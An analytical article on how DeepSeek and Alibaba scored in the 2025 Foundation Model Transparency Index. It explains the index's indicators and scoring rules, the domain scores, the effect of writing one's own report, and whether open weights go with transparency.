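# How Chinese AI developers score on transparency indices

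## What does a transparency index count, and how is a point awarded?

A transparency index ranks AI companies by how much they tell the public about how their models are built, tested, released and used. The best known is the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI), which researchers at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) started in 2023 with colleagues at MIT and Princeton. *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, an announcement from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), explained that policymakers need this information to write meaningful rules, and consumers need it to understand a model's limits or seek redress for harm. The third edition, published in December 2025, was the first to score Chinese companies. DeepSeek, a startup owned by the hedge fund High-Flyer, scored 32 out of 100, and Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group that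 develops the Qwen models, scored 26. The average across 13 companies was 41, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that developers can adapt to many tasks. The models behind ChatGPT and other chatbots are examples. Training sets the model's parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Some companies keep the weights private and sell access to the model over the internet. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Both Chinese models in the 2025 index, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3, are open-weight.

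Open source AI is a stricter standard. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the usual definition of open source software, also asks for the training code and either the training data or detailed information about it. Few well-known models meet this standard. In *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that provided the information about training data that the definition requires. Someone who downloads Qwen 3 can run and modify it, but will not find a list of the web pages and books Alibaba trained it on.

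These companies appear in transparency, openness and safety rankings, and a high place in one does not predict a high place in another. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind that index's latest edition, defines transparency as public access to information, and openness as public access to at least the model's weights. Writer, a US firm that sells models to businesses, came second in the index with 72 points, although it keeps its weights private. An openness index ranks models by which parts the developer has released and on what licence terms. For example, the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework sorts models into classes, and IBM reports on its page *Granite trust, safety and security* that its Granite models qualify for Class III. A safety index grades companies on how well they manage the risks of their models, so the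 graders have to judge quality as well as disclosure. Krishan (2026) reports in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* that seven independent experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index.

### A hundred yes-or-no questions

The FMTI consists of 100 questions, called indicators. They are grouped into three domains, which range from the resources used to build a model to the people who use it, and each domain has subdomains.

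| Domain | Indicators | Subdomains, with the number of indicators in each |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream: what went into the model | 34 | Data acquisition (12), data processing (3), data properties (5), compute (9), methods (3), other resources (2) |
| Model: the model and its release | 30 | Model information (4), model access (4), capabilities (4), risks (5), model mitigations (5), release (8) |
| Downstream: use after release | 36 | Usage data (5), impact (7), post-deployment monitoring (7), model behaviour policy (4), downstream mitigations (5), acceptable use policy (5), accountability (3) |

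"Compute" here means the processing power used in training, along with the associated energy use, water use and carbon emissions. "Mitigations" are measures against misuse or harmful output. Each indicator has a name, a one-line question, notes on what satisfies it and a sample answer.

A company gets 1 or 0 on each indicator, and all indicators count equally. Releasing the model's weights, which some would call the most consequential disclosure a developer can make, earns one point, the same as publishing an organisation chart or the terms of use. A topic's share of the total depends on how many indicators the team wrote for it, so a company can earn twelve points for data acquisition but only three for accountability.

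The index team scores each company on a single flagship model. For the 2025 edition, the seven companies that agreed to take part each chose their flagship as of May 2025 in consultation with the team, based on spending on the model, its capability and its effect on society. DeepSeek and Alibaba were not among the seven. DeepSeek's score of 32 is for DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's 26 is for Qwen 3, and neither score covers later releases. The choice of flagship alone can change a company's score. The French company Mistral lost the point for open weights because its flagship was an open-weight model in 2024 and a closed one, Mistral Medium 3, in 2025.

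Each company's scores are based on a transparency report that lists the evidence for each indicator. Companies can write their own reports, and seven did in 2025. The index team wrote the other six, including those for both Chinese companies. Two team members then scored every indicator independently. Wan and colleagues report that the scorers agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the remaining 138 by discussion. Each company then had a week to send a first response to its scores.

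A company that says nothing about an item always scores 0, but it can earn the point without handing over the information. It can state that it does not engage in the practice. IBM has the two points on training with customers' data because it says it does not use customers' prompts for training. A company can also state that a contract forbids disclosure, as IBM did for its payments to one data supplier, or admit that it does not have the information. Wan and colleagues introduced a general rule on such gaps in 2025, partly after talking to the companies. For instance, a developer that rents computing power may depend on the cloud provider for its energy figures, and it gets the point if it admits this and names the provider.

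### Indicator 10: who are the data workers?

Developers or their suppliers pay people to write, label and correct much of the data that shapes a model's answers. Indicator 10, "Data laborer practices", covers these people's working conditions. For each of up to five of the developer's largest sources of human-made data, the team asks for the workers' pay in dollars or local currency, every country where at least a quarter of them are located, and a description of their protections. Under the notes, a developer also gets the point if it discloses that it is not aware of the practices.

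The sample answer describes an imaginary company with two sources of labor. An in-house team in the United States earns 20 dollars an hour and handles data that needs no special protections. An outside vendor hires workers in Kenya for 15,000 shillings a month and has safeguards for those who deal with toxic or unsafe content.

For Alibaba, the team used the technical report on Qwen 3, the developer's paper on how it designed, trained and tested the model. Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report* gives a score of 0 for labour practices because the team found no information about them. Two indicators earlier, however, it quotes a passage of the technical report in which human annotators check answers that another model had repeatedly failed to get right. So people did work on the data, but Alibaba published nothing about their conditions. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*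 gives DeepSeek a 0 for the same reason, although the developer's paper on R1 also mentions human annotators.

Writer got the point even though it said it did not know the labour practices, including pay, at the third parties whose employees produced any human-made data it used. The scorers accepted this answer, noting in Stanford CRFM's *Writer Transparency Report* that the company had explained why it did not know. Under the previous indicator, however, Writer describes in detail what it told its annotators to do, including how medical specialists should code patient records.

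IBM got the point differently, by stating that it had acquired no "net new human-generated data". The questions about workers therefore did not apply, and Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* awards all three points on human-made data. However, IBM also lists Scale among its suppliers of licensed data, and the index's notes give Scale AI as an example of a source of new human-generated data. IBM's statements can both be true, since it may have licensed data that already existed. Readers cannot tell from the report whether it did, because the scorers' reason only repeats IBM's answer.

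Two of these four companies have the point, although none of the four has published a data worker's wage. There is still a fair case for the rule, because a customer or labour inspector learns from Writer's admission that the company does not know how its suppliers treat their workers, and learns nothing from Alibaba's silence. But the rule is looser here than for most gaps of this sort, where the developer must name the party that holds the information. Writer earned its point on indicator 10 without naming a supplier.

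### What the total leaves out

Scorers award a point when a developer makes the information public, whether or not the practice it describes is good. A company that paid its Kenyan workers half the sample wage would get the same point for saying so, and a developer whose risk tests turned out badly would get the point for publishing the results. IBM's 95, the highest score in the index's history, measures how much IBM disclosed.

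In *What Carries Forward*, Islam and Zaman (2026) applied 24 of the 2025 indicators to 41 model releases. They treat a zero as a finding that the documents fall short of the requirement. A zero isn't evidence that the developer didn't do the work, since a developer may filter its training data thoroughly and never describe how.

All-or-nothing scoring also hides partial answers. Only two of the 41 releases earned the point for stating the compute used in the final training run. Islam and Zaman found that some of the others gave processor hours or a compute budget, but without enough detail on the method or the training stage. Their developers got the same score on this item as those that published nothing about compute.

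A total also doesn't show which questions a company answered. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, two generations of an open source model family, both scored 17 out of 24 in the same study. But OLMo 3 gained three points that OLMo 2 had missed, including one for the hardware used in training, and lost three others, including one for the amount of compute. The individual indicators are much more informative than the total for comparing companies, or two models from one company.

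### Three editions, two sets of questions

The first edition, in October 2023, covered ten companies, none of them Chinese. The team gathered public information itself, and the average score was 37. For the second edition, in May 2024, the team kept the same 100 indicators but asked companies to submit reports, which could include previously unpublished information. Fourteen companies did, none of them Chinese, and the average score rose to 58. Wan and colleagues attribute much of the rise to the new procedure, since companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. They added Chinese developers in 2025 because Chinese models had become much more capable over the preceding year.

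The 2025 edition also changed most of the questions. Of its 100 indicators, 55 are new and 9 are unchanged, and the team rewrote, split or merged older ones to make the other 36. Some became harder to satisfy. In 2024 a company could get a point for any clear description of several capabilities, even an incomplete one, but the team came to think that phrases like "text generation" were uninformative. A company now has to list the capabilities it specifically worked on in post-training, the later stage in which a developer refines a model's behaviour. The questions about data workers changed too. Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Labs*, a company report from the 2024 edition, has one indicator on the use of human labour in preparing data and another on the employment of the workers. A reasonable best-effort description was enough for the first.

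The average then fell from 58 to 41. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* reported both the drop and the change of criteria. It is difficult to say how much of the fall comes from the harder questions, because the set of companies also changed and fewer of them wrote their own reports. Some of the fall certainly reflects reduced disclosure. Seven of the nine companies in both editions scored lower in 2025, and Wan and colleagues found that some companies had withdrawn information. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025, and the Israeli developer AI21 Labs stopped giving the size of its training data.

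Readers can therefore compare answers to a single question across years if its wording has not changed, but they cannot directly compare totals. DeepSeek's score of 32 and the 2023 average of 37, for example, come from different questionnaires. DeepSeek's score is directly comparable only with those of the other twelve companies in the 2025 edition.

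## What did DeepSeek and Alibaba score, and how far does the method explain it?

DeepSeek came eighth of the thirteen companies in the 2025 index, one point ahead of Meta, and Alibaba came tenth. These were still their latest scores in early December 2026, when the December 2025 edition was the newest on Stanford CRFM's website. By then, Wan and colleagues had published their paper on that edition in Transactions on Machine Learning Research. The table gives all thirteen totals. It also shows who wrote each transparency report, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025).

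| Rank | Company | Country | Flagship model | Report written by | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | IBM | US | Granite 3.3 | Company | 95 |
| 2 | Writer | US | Palmyra X5 | Company | 72 |
| 3 | AI21 Labs | Israel | Jamba 1.6 | Company | 66 |
| 4 | Anthropic | US | Claude 4 | Index team | 46 |
| 5 | Google | US | Gemini 2.5 | Company | 41 |
| 6 | Amazon | US | Nova Premier | Company | 39 |
| 7 | OpenAI | US | o3 | Company | 35 |
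| 8 | DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek-R1 | Index team | 32 |
| 9 | Meta | US | Llama 4 | Company | 31 |
| 10 | Alibaba | China | Qwen 3 | Index team | 26 |
| 11 | Mistral | France | Mistral Medium 3 | Index team | 18 |
| 12 | Midjourney | US | Midjourney V7 | Index team | 14 |
| 12 | xAI | US | Grok 3 | Index team | 14 |

Two of these totals differ from figures in the paper's passage on the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, where Wan and colleagues give Anthropic 43 points and Meta 28. The figures in the table are correct, because only they produce the paper's reported overall average of 40.69.

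The lower figures look like leftovers from a draft in which DeepSeek also scored lower. The same passage ranks Meta eighth, which is only possible if DeepSeek had no more than 28 points at the time. Another passage puts the average of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta at 25.3, whereas their final scores average 29.7. So DeepSeek seems to have gained at least four points late in the process. One possible source is the version of the R1 paper that Nature published in September 2025, after the team's initial scoring in July and August. Stanford CRFM's report on DeepSeek uses that version in its evidence for four of the company's points.

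### Scores by domain

The domain scores below come from the indicator-level reports and from the subdomain percentages in the paper.

| Domain | DeepSeek | Alibaba | Average, six team-written reports | Average, seven company-written reports | Average, all 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream (34 indicators) | 11 | 6 | 3.5 | 14.0 | 9.2 |
| Model (30) | 14 | 12 | 9.8 | 17.1 | 13.8 |
| Downstream (36) | 7 | 8 | 11.7 | 23.0 | 17.8 |
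| Total (100) | 32 | 26 | 25.0 | 54.1 | 40.7 |

DeepSeek falls short of the overall average only in the downstream domain, which covers what happens after release. It scores nearly eleven points below average there, but almost two points above average upstream, and it matches the average in the model domain. Its downstream score of 7 is the lowest of any company, below even xAI and Midjourney. Alibaba is below average in all three domains, with two thirds of its shortfall downstream.

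Among the six companies whose reports the team wrote, the two Chinese companies earned most of the upstream points. Of the 21 points the six earned in total, DeepSeek got eleven, Alibaba six, Anthropic three and xAI one. Mistral and Midjourney got none.

DeepSeek and Alibaba also earned their points on mostly the same indicators. Wan and colleagues found that their scores matched on 88 of the 100 indicators, the most of any pair of companies. Midjourney and xAI also matched on 88, but with only 14 points each they had to match on at least 72, whereas the minimum for DeepSeek and Alibaba was 42.

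Of the 88 indicators on which DeepSeek and Alibaba agree, neither company scored on 65 and both scored on 23. They therefore agree on 23 of the 35 indicators on which at least one of them scored, or about two thirds. OpenAI and Anthropic agree on 33 out of 48 by the same count, so the two Chinese companies are no more alike on this measure than these two American rivals.

The remaining twelve indicators account for the six-point difference in their totals. Alibaba has three points that DeepSeek lacks. It explains how it labels and retires versions of its model, and it describes protections against attacks for outside developers and for business customers. DeepSeek has nine that Alibaba lacks:

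- five upstream, of which two are for data processing and three for compute;
- three in the model domain, for a list of risks, a list of mitigations and one item about the release;
- one downstream, for how the model should behave.

### The gap with American companies

The nine American companies average 43.0 and the two Chinese ones 29.0. IBM's score accounts for much of that gap. Wan and colleagues calculate that the American average falls to 36.5 without IBM, and leaving out Writer as well would lower it to 31.4. An average describes the American companies poorly because their scores range from 14 to 95. Six of the nine score higher than DeepSeek, two score lower than Alibaba, and Meta scores between the two Chinese companies.

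Six of the nine American companies wrote their own reports, but neither Chinese company did. The team wrote the reports for the other three American companies, Anthropic, Midjourney and xAI, which average 24.7 points, about four fewer than the Chinese pair. Three companies are too few to establish anything about American developers, especially when one scored 46 and the other two scored 14 each. But the comparison does show that the 14-point gap doesn't separate the effect of nationality from that of whether a company wrote its own report.

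Wan and colleagues compare American companies with all the others in their chart, so that each group has at least four members. They warn that their data cannot support finer conclusions about geography.

### Who was asked, and who answered

The team contacted 23 companies in late April 2025, and seven wrote their own reports. According to Stanford CRFM, the share of contacted companies that submitted reports fell from 74% in 2024 to 30%. All seven had taken part in 2024, so no company new to the index, from any country, wrote its own report.

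At least five of the 23 were Chinese. Zhipu AI did not reply, Baidu and 01.AI declined, and DeepSeek and Alibaba did not submit reports either. The team made some effort to reach them, as Wan and colleagues thank four people for help in engaging Chinese companies. They also list some of the reasons companies gave for declining. One said it did not see itself as an AI developer, another said this kind of transparency did not suit a business that sells to enterprises, and a third said its staff were too busy. Wan and colleagues don't say which company gave which reason, so Baidu's and 01.AI's reasons are unknown.

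The team wrote six reports itself, on companies it considered too important to leave out: DeepSeek and Alibaba as the leading Chinese developers, Anthropic and xAI as developers at the technical frontier, Midjourney to represent image models, and Mistral to represent Europe. Zhipu, Baidu and 01.AI got no report and therefore no score. Because the only other Chinese score is Alibaba's, readers can't tell from the index whether DeepSeek's 32 is high or low for a Chinese developer.

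### Does writing the report earn points?

A company that wrote its own report had four weeks, or up to six with an extension, to gather answers from its departments and clear unpublished information for release. For the other six companies, the team searched company websites, code repositories, technical papers and regulatory filings, and could give credit only for what it found. The company-written reports average 54 points and the team-written ones 25. DeepSeek and Alibaba are both in the team-written group, where DeepSeek scored seven points above the average and Alibaba one. Only Anthropic scored higher in that group.

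Wan and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between 54 and 25. Writing a report may itself earn points, because a company can disclose things that outsiders could not have found, such as its organisation chart. In that case, DeepSeek's and Alibaba's scores understate what they would tell someone who asked. Or the companies that decline to write one may be more secretive to begin with and would have scored low anyway, in which case the two companies' scores are about right.

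Considerable evidence suggests that companies score higher when they write their own reports. On about a third of the indicators, only companies that did so got the point. These indicators are concentrated upstream, where they make up 59% of the total, compared with 17% in the model domain and 22% downstream. The score gap is also widest upstream, where team-written reports average a quarter of what company-written ones do, compared with a little over half in the other two domains. Wan and colleagues present these last figures as shares of indicators satisfied, but they match the domain scores only as ratios between the two groups. DeepSeek is an exception because it submitted nothing, but had already published enough about R1 and its base model to come within three points of the company-written upstream average.

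In the exchange after the first scoring, companies clarified, corrected or added to their answers on an average of 18.9 indicators. This raised their scores by an average of 9.7 points, and AI21 Labs gained 19. Both averages fit a group of seven companies, presumably the seven that had written reports. If so, their drafts averaged about 44 points before the exchange, and the exchange produced about a third of the final gap between the two groups.

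DeepSeek and Alibaba could also have picked up points the way IBM and Writer did, by saying that they do not do something or lack the information. The notes and sample answers in Stanford CRFM's report on DeepSeek allow this on at least eleven indicators where DeepSeek scored 0. They cover:

- free credits for outside researchers;
- testing by outsiders before release;
- contracts with risk evaluators;
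- measures against theft of the weights;
- thresholds at which a risk would stop a release;
- data on the outside products that use the model;
- data on business customers;
- rewards for people who find flaws;
- a procedure for reporting flaws;
- legal protection for independent researchers;
- evaluations coordinated with governments after release.

Alibaba scored 0 on the same eleven. If the companies had answered each of these questions, by describing what they do or saying that they do nothing, DeepSeek would have scored 43 points and Alibaba 37, putting DeepSeek above the 2025 average and Alibaba a little below it.

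They did have a chance to answer, because the team also sent draft scores to the companies that had not taken part. DeepSeek responded but still scored 0 on all eleven. Of the six, Wan and colleagues name only DeepSeek and Anthropic as having engaged at this stage, so Alibaba apparently did not contest its draft scores. Some of these answers would be awkward to give, since few companies would want to announce that they have no protection against theft of their model, even for a point. But a company that stays silent to avoid an awkward answer is being less transparent and should score lower.

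Wan and colleagues tested the secrecy explanation with six indicators that depend on something inherently public, such as downloadable weights, a change log or terms of use. The team could have found these whether or not the company wrote a report, so participation should make no difference. Companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 out of 6 and the others 3.5. The direction of this gap fits the secrecy explanation, but the gap is proportionally much smaller than the one in total scores, where the first group has more than twice as many points. DeepSeek got four of the six, which puts it between the two averages. The test is rough because it covers only six indicators and thirteen companies, and because releasing weights is a business decision as well as a disclosure.

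Taking part does not guarantee a high score. Meta wrote its own report and finished a point behind DeepSeek. Amazon acknowledged that it does not publish the information for 33 indicators, and Google did so for 30. Anthropic wrote its own report in 2024 and left the job to the team in 2025. Its score fell by five points, while Google's fell by six even though Google wrote its own report both times. Anthropic's staff engaged extensively with the team over the draft, so whether a company works on the report seems to matter more than who writes it. Mistral made the same switch as Anthropic and lost 37 points, but its flagship had also changed to a closed model.

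Stanford HAI's summary of the index attributes the pattern mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency. That fits the top of the table, where IBM is 63 points ahead of DeepSeek, a gap that no change of procedure would close. The method matters more lower in the table. Judging by the average gain from the exchange over drafts and the count of unanswered questions, DeepSeek and Alibaba probably each lost something like ten points by not taking part. That is about the whole gap between DeepSeek and the average, and about two thirds of the gap for Alibaba.

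### Searching in English, with American questions

Wan and colleagues say the index may be unfair to companies outside the United States in two ways. The team searched largely in English and through Google, so it may have missed documents in other languages. The whole team also works in the United States, so it may have written some of the questions with American or Western institutions in mind. They raise both points when discussing the downstream domain, which accounts for most of the Chinese companies' shortfall.

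To reduce the language problem, a Chinese-speaking author scored the relevant indicators from Chinese documents and did an extra round of searches for both companies. The reports show traces of this work. Stanford CRFM quotes a DeepSeek user agreement that calls the company "Depth Seeker", apparently a literal translation of its Chinese name. The team also found a page on the website of CCTV, the Chinese state broadcaster, about a deal under which Alibaba seems to license data from China Media Group. Stanford CRFM still gives Alibaba 0 for licensed data because the index accepts only official company sources, and Alibaba's own documents do not mention any licensed data. The same rule applies to American companies.

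The team also used an AI agent, built on Anthropic's Claude 4, to look for evidence on the six companies that had not written reports. The agent could run up to ten web searches for each indicator. On average, it found evidence the team had overlooked on 13 indicators per company and missed evidence the team had found on eight. People checked the agent's results, which included irrelevant material, and decided all the scores.

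Alibaba's results are the most worrying. Wan and colleagues report that the agent found information the team had missed on 16 indicators, 14 of them downstream, the most downstream finds for any company. The agent also missed information that the team had found on 16 indicators. Alibaba's score of 26 reflects both sets of findings, but two searches that each missed this much probably did not find everything between them. The agent made fewer finds for DeepSeek, 11 in total, five of them downstream. It is also better suited to catching information the team overlooked than to overcoming a language barrier, since its instructions are in English and don't tell it to look for Chinese pages.

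DeepSeek scored 0 on each of the first twenty downstream indicators, which cover usage, impact, monitoring and the first question on model behaviour. For ten of them, the team found something relevant but judged it insufficient. For example, it found that users can rate answers, but it found no summary of their feedback, which the indicator also requires. Language is unlikely to be the main problem in these cases, although a fuller Chinese document could still have changed the result. For the other ten, which include the number of users, their countries and the largest government contracts, the team found nothing. A document that the team never saw could have earned any of these points, but nobody has published evidence that such documents exist.

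The concern about American concepts is easiest to see in the indicator on coordinating evaluations with governments after release. Wan and colleagues use this example, noting that Chinese companies may work with their government in other ways that allow it to oversee them. The notes to the indicator mention AI safety institutes, national security agencies, national laboratories and international bodies such as the UN and the G7, the second of which does not include China. One sample answer names the British AI safety institute. However, the notes do not exclude Chinese bodies, and the other sample answer states that the company does not coordinate with any government. DeepSeek could have got the point either by naming a Chinese agency and the kind of evaluation involved or by saying that there was no such coordination.

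## Which points came from releasing open weights?

DeepSeek and Alibaba each earned one point for releasing open weights. That release almost automatically brings two more points, for describing the model's size and architecture, because nobody can run a downloaded model without that information. Their other points for how they describe and release their models came from technical reports, product pages and announcements, which a developer with closed weights could also publish.

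The table covers the subdomains for model information, model access and release, plus a downstream indicator on whether users can see the model's reasoning. It omits five indicators on which neither company scored. The last column follows from the counts and subdomain scores that Wan and colleagues report. Some entries are ranges because the researchers do not name every company.

| Origin of the point | Indicator | DeepSeek | Alibaba | Closed-weight developers with the point (of 8) |
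|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Open weights | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Nearly automatic | Basic model properties | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nearly automatic | Deeper model properties | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Documents | Model dependencies | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Documents | Agent protocols | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Documents | Versioning protocol | 0 | 1 | Up to 4 |
| Documents | Change log | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Documents | Roadmap | 1 | 1 | At least 4 |
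| Documents | Distribution channels | 1 | 1 | At least 4 |
| Documents | Quantization | 1 | 0 | At least 3 |
| Documents | Terms of use | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Documents | Visible reasoning text | 1 | 1 | At least 1 |
| | Total | 11 | 11 | |

### Size and architecture

To get the point for open weights, a developer must let the public download them for free. It may set some restrictions, for example on certain countries, if it states them. DeepSeek and Alibaba offer their weights on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and on its Chinese counterpart, ModelScope.

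The indicator on basic properties covers the kinds of input and output, the model's size, its components and its architecture. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, and the eight models in the Qwen 3 family range from 0.6 billion to 235 billion. A company that releases a model's weights can hardly keep these numbers secret, since anyone with the file can count the parameters.

The point for deeper properties requires the developer to describe the architecture in enough detail for an outsider to rebuild it. Both companies got this point for a configuration file, a short text file that lists details such as the number of layers and their width. Software reads this file to assemble the network before loading the weights, so a release without it would be of little use. All five open-weight developers have this point, and no closed developer does.

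Among closed developers, only Writer has the point for basic properties, so a company can describe its model without releasing it. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI score zero on model information, while DeepSeek and Alibaba have three of the four points.

Their third point is for naming the models from which theirs derive. This point depends less on releasing weights, because a weights file does not list the models it was built from, and Anthropic and Writer earned the same point with closed models. DeepSeek's paper names DeepSeek-V3-Base as the starting point for R1. Alibaba says it made six smaller Qwen 3 models by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, and names the two larger Qwen 3 models it used as teachers.

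Neither Chinese company earned the fourth point, which requires developers to publish the time and computing power needed to run the model on a specified task and specified hardware. Only IBM and Writer published such figures. The index gives no credit for making it possible for others to measure them. This seems a little hard on open-weight developers, since anyone with suitable hardware can run Qwen 3 and measure its speed. Outsiders can time a closed model's answers too, but they usually cannot see what hardware produced them.

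### Points that any developer could earn

DeepSeek and Alibaba score 50% on model access, with one point for the weights and one for agent protocols, which are specifications for how a model exchanges messages with tools, services or other models. Alibaba states in its documentation that Qwen 3 works with the Model Context Protocol, a widely used agent protocol that Anthropic introduced, and includes worked examples. Six other companies also score 50% on model access, including four with closed weights (Amazon, Anthropic, Google and Writer).

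DeepSeek's point looks generous. The indicator requires the developer to list each supported protocol and describe any changes made to it, but the evidence in Stanford CRFM's report is a list of agent frameworks (toolkits for building agents), such as smolagents, that work with DeepSeek's models.

The remaining access indicators cover free credits for outside researchers and special access for selected users. Open weights make both less important but not irrelevant, because a university group can download R1 for free and still be unable to afford a server that can run its 671 billion parameters. Stanford CRFM found that Alibaba's cloud business describes programmes for universities, but found no procedure for requesting credits to use Qwen.

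In the release subdomain, both companies score 63%, slightly below the 13-company average of 69%. OpenAI and Midjourney get the same score with closed models. Despite its name, the subdomain mostly covers documentation. Every company in the index has the points for a change log and terms of use, and nine published a roadmap, according to Wan and colleagues.

DeepSeek earned its roadmap point by telling readers of its V3 model announcement to look forward to "multimodal support", the ability to handle images or other media as well as text. It gave no date, although the indicator's notes describe a roadmap as having approximate timelines or milestones. Alibaba was more specific, having announced an open release of a model called QwQ-Max, smaller versions for personal devices and an app for its chatbot.

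The scorers were stricter about the stages of release. DeepSeek had published dates for a preview in November 2024, the full release in January 2025 and an upgrade in May 2025, but it got 0 because the team could not tell whether these were all the stages. Wan and colleagues cite Google as an example of disclosure, quoting a passage on how it "may start with testing internally" before widening access. That passage describes Google's general practice and gives no dates for Gemini 2.5, so DeepSeek's announcements tell a reader more about the release itself. Alibaba got 0 because the team found no information about its stages. Neither company got the point for risk thresholds, which concerns their safety testing.

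The two companies differ on two release indicators. Alibaba gets the point for versioning because it promises 30 days' notice before it retires a dated version of a model and three months' notice for a main model. DeepSeek labels its versions by date but does not say how it retires them. These policies matter to customers who use the companies' own servers, but someone who has downloaded the weights can keep using an old version indefinitely.

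DeepSeek received the point for quantization, which means storing or running a model at lower numerical precision to save memory and computing power. The configuration file gives the precision of the downloadable weights. DeepSeek also published a page saying that its servers run R1 mostly at 8-bit precision, with some operations at 16-bit. Alibaba offers Qwen 3 for download at several levels of precision and labels each one, but it lost the point because it did not state the precision it uses on Alibaba Cloud, where customers pay it to run the model.

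### Visible reasoning text

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they give an answer. DeepSeek and Alibaba both earned the point for letting users see these steps. For DeepSeek, the team cited a guide for software developers that explains how to retrieve R1's reasoning separately from its answer. For Alibaba, it cited the Qwen 3 page on Hugging Face, where the model's reasoning appears between markers before the answer.

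This indicator is hard to classify. People who run the weights on their own computers can see everything the model generates, so an open-weight developer cannot hide the reasoning from them. The developer could still hide the reasoning in its own app, and a closed developer could choose to show it. Anthropic, a closed developer, has this point and the other three in the subdomain on model behaviour.

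The rule is also fairly lenient. A summary of the reasoning is enough, and a developer that provides neither the text nor a summary is supposed to justify that. In the sample answer, an imaginary company withholds most of the reasoning from users to prevent other developers from distilling its model, so a company can apparently get the point by explaining why it shows users almost nothing. DeepSeek and Alibaba disclosed considerably more than the company in the sample answer.

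### What the scores would be without these points

All five open-weight developers have the points for open weights, basic properties and deeper properties. The table shows their scores and ranks without them.

| Company | Actual score (rank) | Without the point for weights | Without size and architecture as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 (1) | 94 (1) | 92 (1) |
| AI21 Labs | 66 (3) | 65 (3) | 63 (3) |
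| DeepSeek | 32 (8) | 31 (8) | 29 (8) |
| Meta | 31 (9) | 30 (9) | 28 (9) |
| Alibaba | 26 (10) | 25 (10) | 23 (10) |

No company changes rank. If only DeepSeek lost the points, it would tie with Meta at 31 after the first deduction and drop to ninth after the second. Alibaba would stay tenth in either case, because the next company, Mistral, has 18.

A stricter count could also remove the points for visible reasoning, distribution channels and quantization, because a public release at least partly reveals all three. DeepSeek would then have 26 points and Alibaba 21. If every other company's score stayed the same, they would rank ninth and tenth.

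This arithmetic assumes that the companies would have published the same documents about a closed model, which may be too generous. A company that wants to protect its weights has reason to protect its methods too, and might not have written such detailed technical reports. DeepSeek in particular could have lost many points, since 11 of its points are upstream. Scores vary widely among closed developers; Writer scored 72 and Mistral 18.

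### Five open-weight developers

The open-weight developers' scores range from 26 to 95, but they differ little on the eight indicators closest to the release, which cover model information and model access. IBM has all eight points, while AI21 Labs, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba have five each. Writer, whose weights are closed, also has five. The 40-point gap between AI21 Labs and Alibaba therefore comes entirely from other subjects. For example, AI21 Labs has 92% of the points for how it acquired its data, and Alibaba has 17%.

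Wan and colleagues class two of the five open-weight developers, IBM and AI21 Labs, as transparent and the other three, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, as relatively opaque. The first group averages 80.5 and the second 29.7. The three in the second group are better known, so people who think of open models as transparent are probably thinking of DeepSeek, Llama or Qwen, whose developers all score below the index average.

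Meta's results show that releasing weights does little to raise a score. Meta released its flagship's weights in both 2024 and 2025, yet its score fell from 60 points to 31, with losses of 8 points upstream, 13 in the model domain and 8 downstream. Part of the drop must be due to the new questions. But Wan and colleagues found that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4 and had stopped disclosing its training stages and their objectives. DeepSeek and Alibaba both earned points for disclosing this information in their technical reports.

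Mistral's score fell from 55 to 18 with its switch to a closed flagship, but the open-weights indicator accounts for only one of the 37 lost points. Mistral lost all 15 of its upstream points and another 22 in the other two domains. Closing the weights may well have gone along with more secrecy, but these scores are not enough to separate that effect from those of the new questions and the team-written report.

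### Does openness go with transparency?

Wan and colleagues conclude that openness correlates with transparency but is not sufficient for it. The second part of this conclusion is secure, because three of the five open-weight developers score below the average of 41. Openness isn't necessary for a high score either, since Writer placed second and is not one of the five.

The correlation between open weights and higher scores is much weaker evidence. The five open-weight developers average 50.0 points and the eight closed ones 34.9, but the 15-point gap depends heavily on IBM. Without IBM, the open group averages 38.8. Without AI21 Labs as well, it averages 29.7, which is below the closed group. Even with both companies included, the open group's median is 32, compared with 37 for the closed group.

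Pairing each open-weight developer with each closed one gives 40 pairs. The open developer has the higher score in 24 of them, compared with the 20 expected if openness made no difference. The correlation between openness and total score is about 0.32, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. With only 13 companies, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance.

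Part of the gap also comes from the index's design, because some indicators assess the release itself. Model information, model access and release account for 4.4 of the 15 points between the two groups. The rest comes from subjects where releasing the weights does not determine the score, and Wan and colleagues report that the upstream domain contributes the most.

A company's business model may explain more of its score than whether it releases open weights. The top three companies, IBM, AI21 Labs and Writer, all sell mainly to other businesses, which have reason to ask how a supplier built a model before relying on it. Among the seven companies that offer both a consumer app and paid access for developers, the two with open weights, DeepSeek and Alibaba, average 29.0, while the five closed companies average 30.8.

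Some evidence does support a real link between open weights and transparency. In 2025, open-weight developers averaged higher than other developers both among companies that wrote their own transparency reports (64.0 against 46.8) and among those whose reports the team wrote (29.0 against 23.0). They also averaged higher in 2023 and 2024, although the gap was smaller in 2024. These comparisons are not independent, since several companies appear in more than one edition, and IBM's score again raises the 2025 open-weight average for company-written reports. A modest link is plausible, but a sample with five open-weight developers is too small to establish one.

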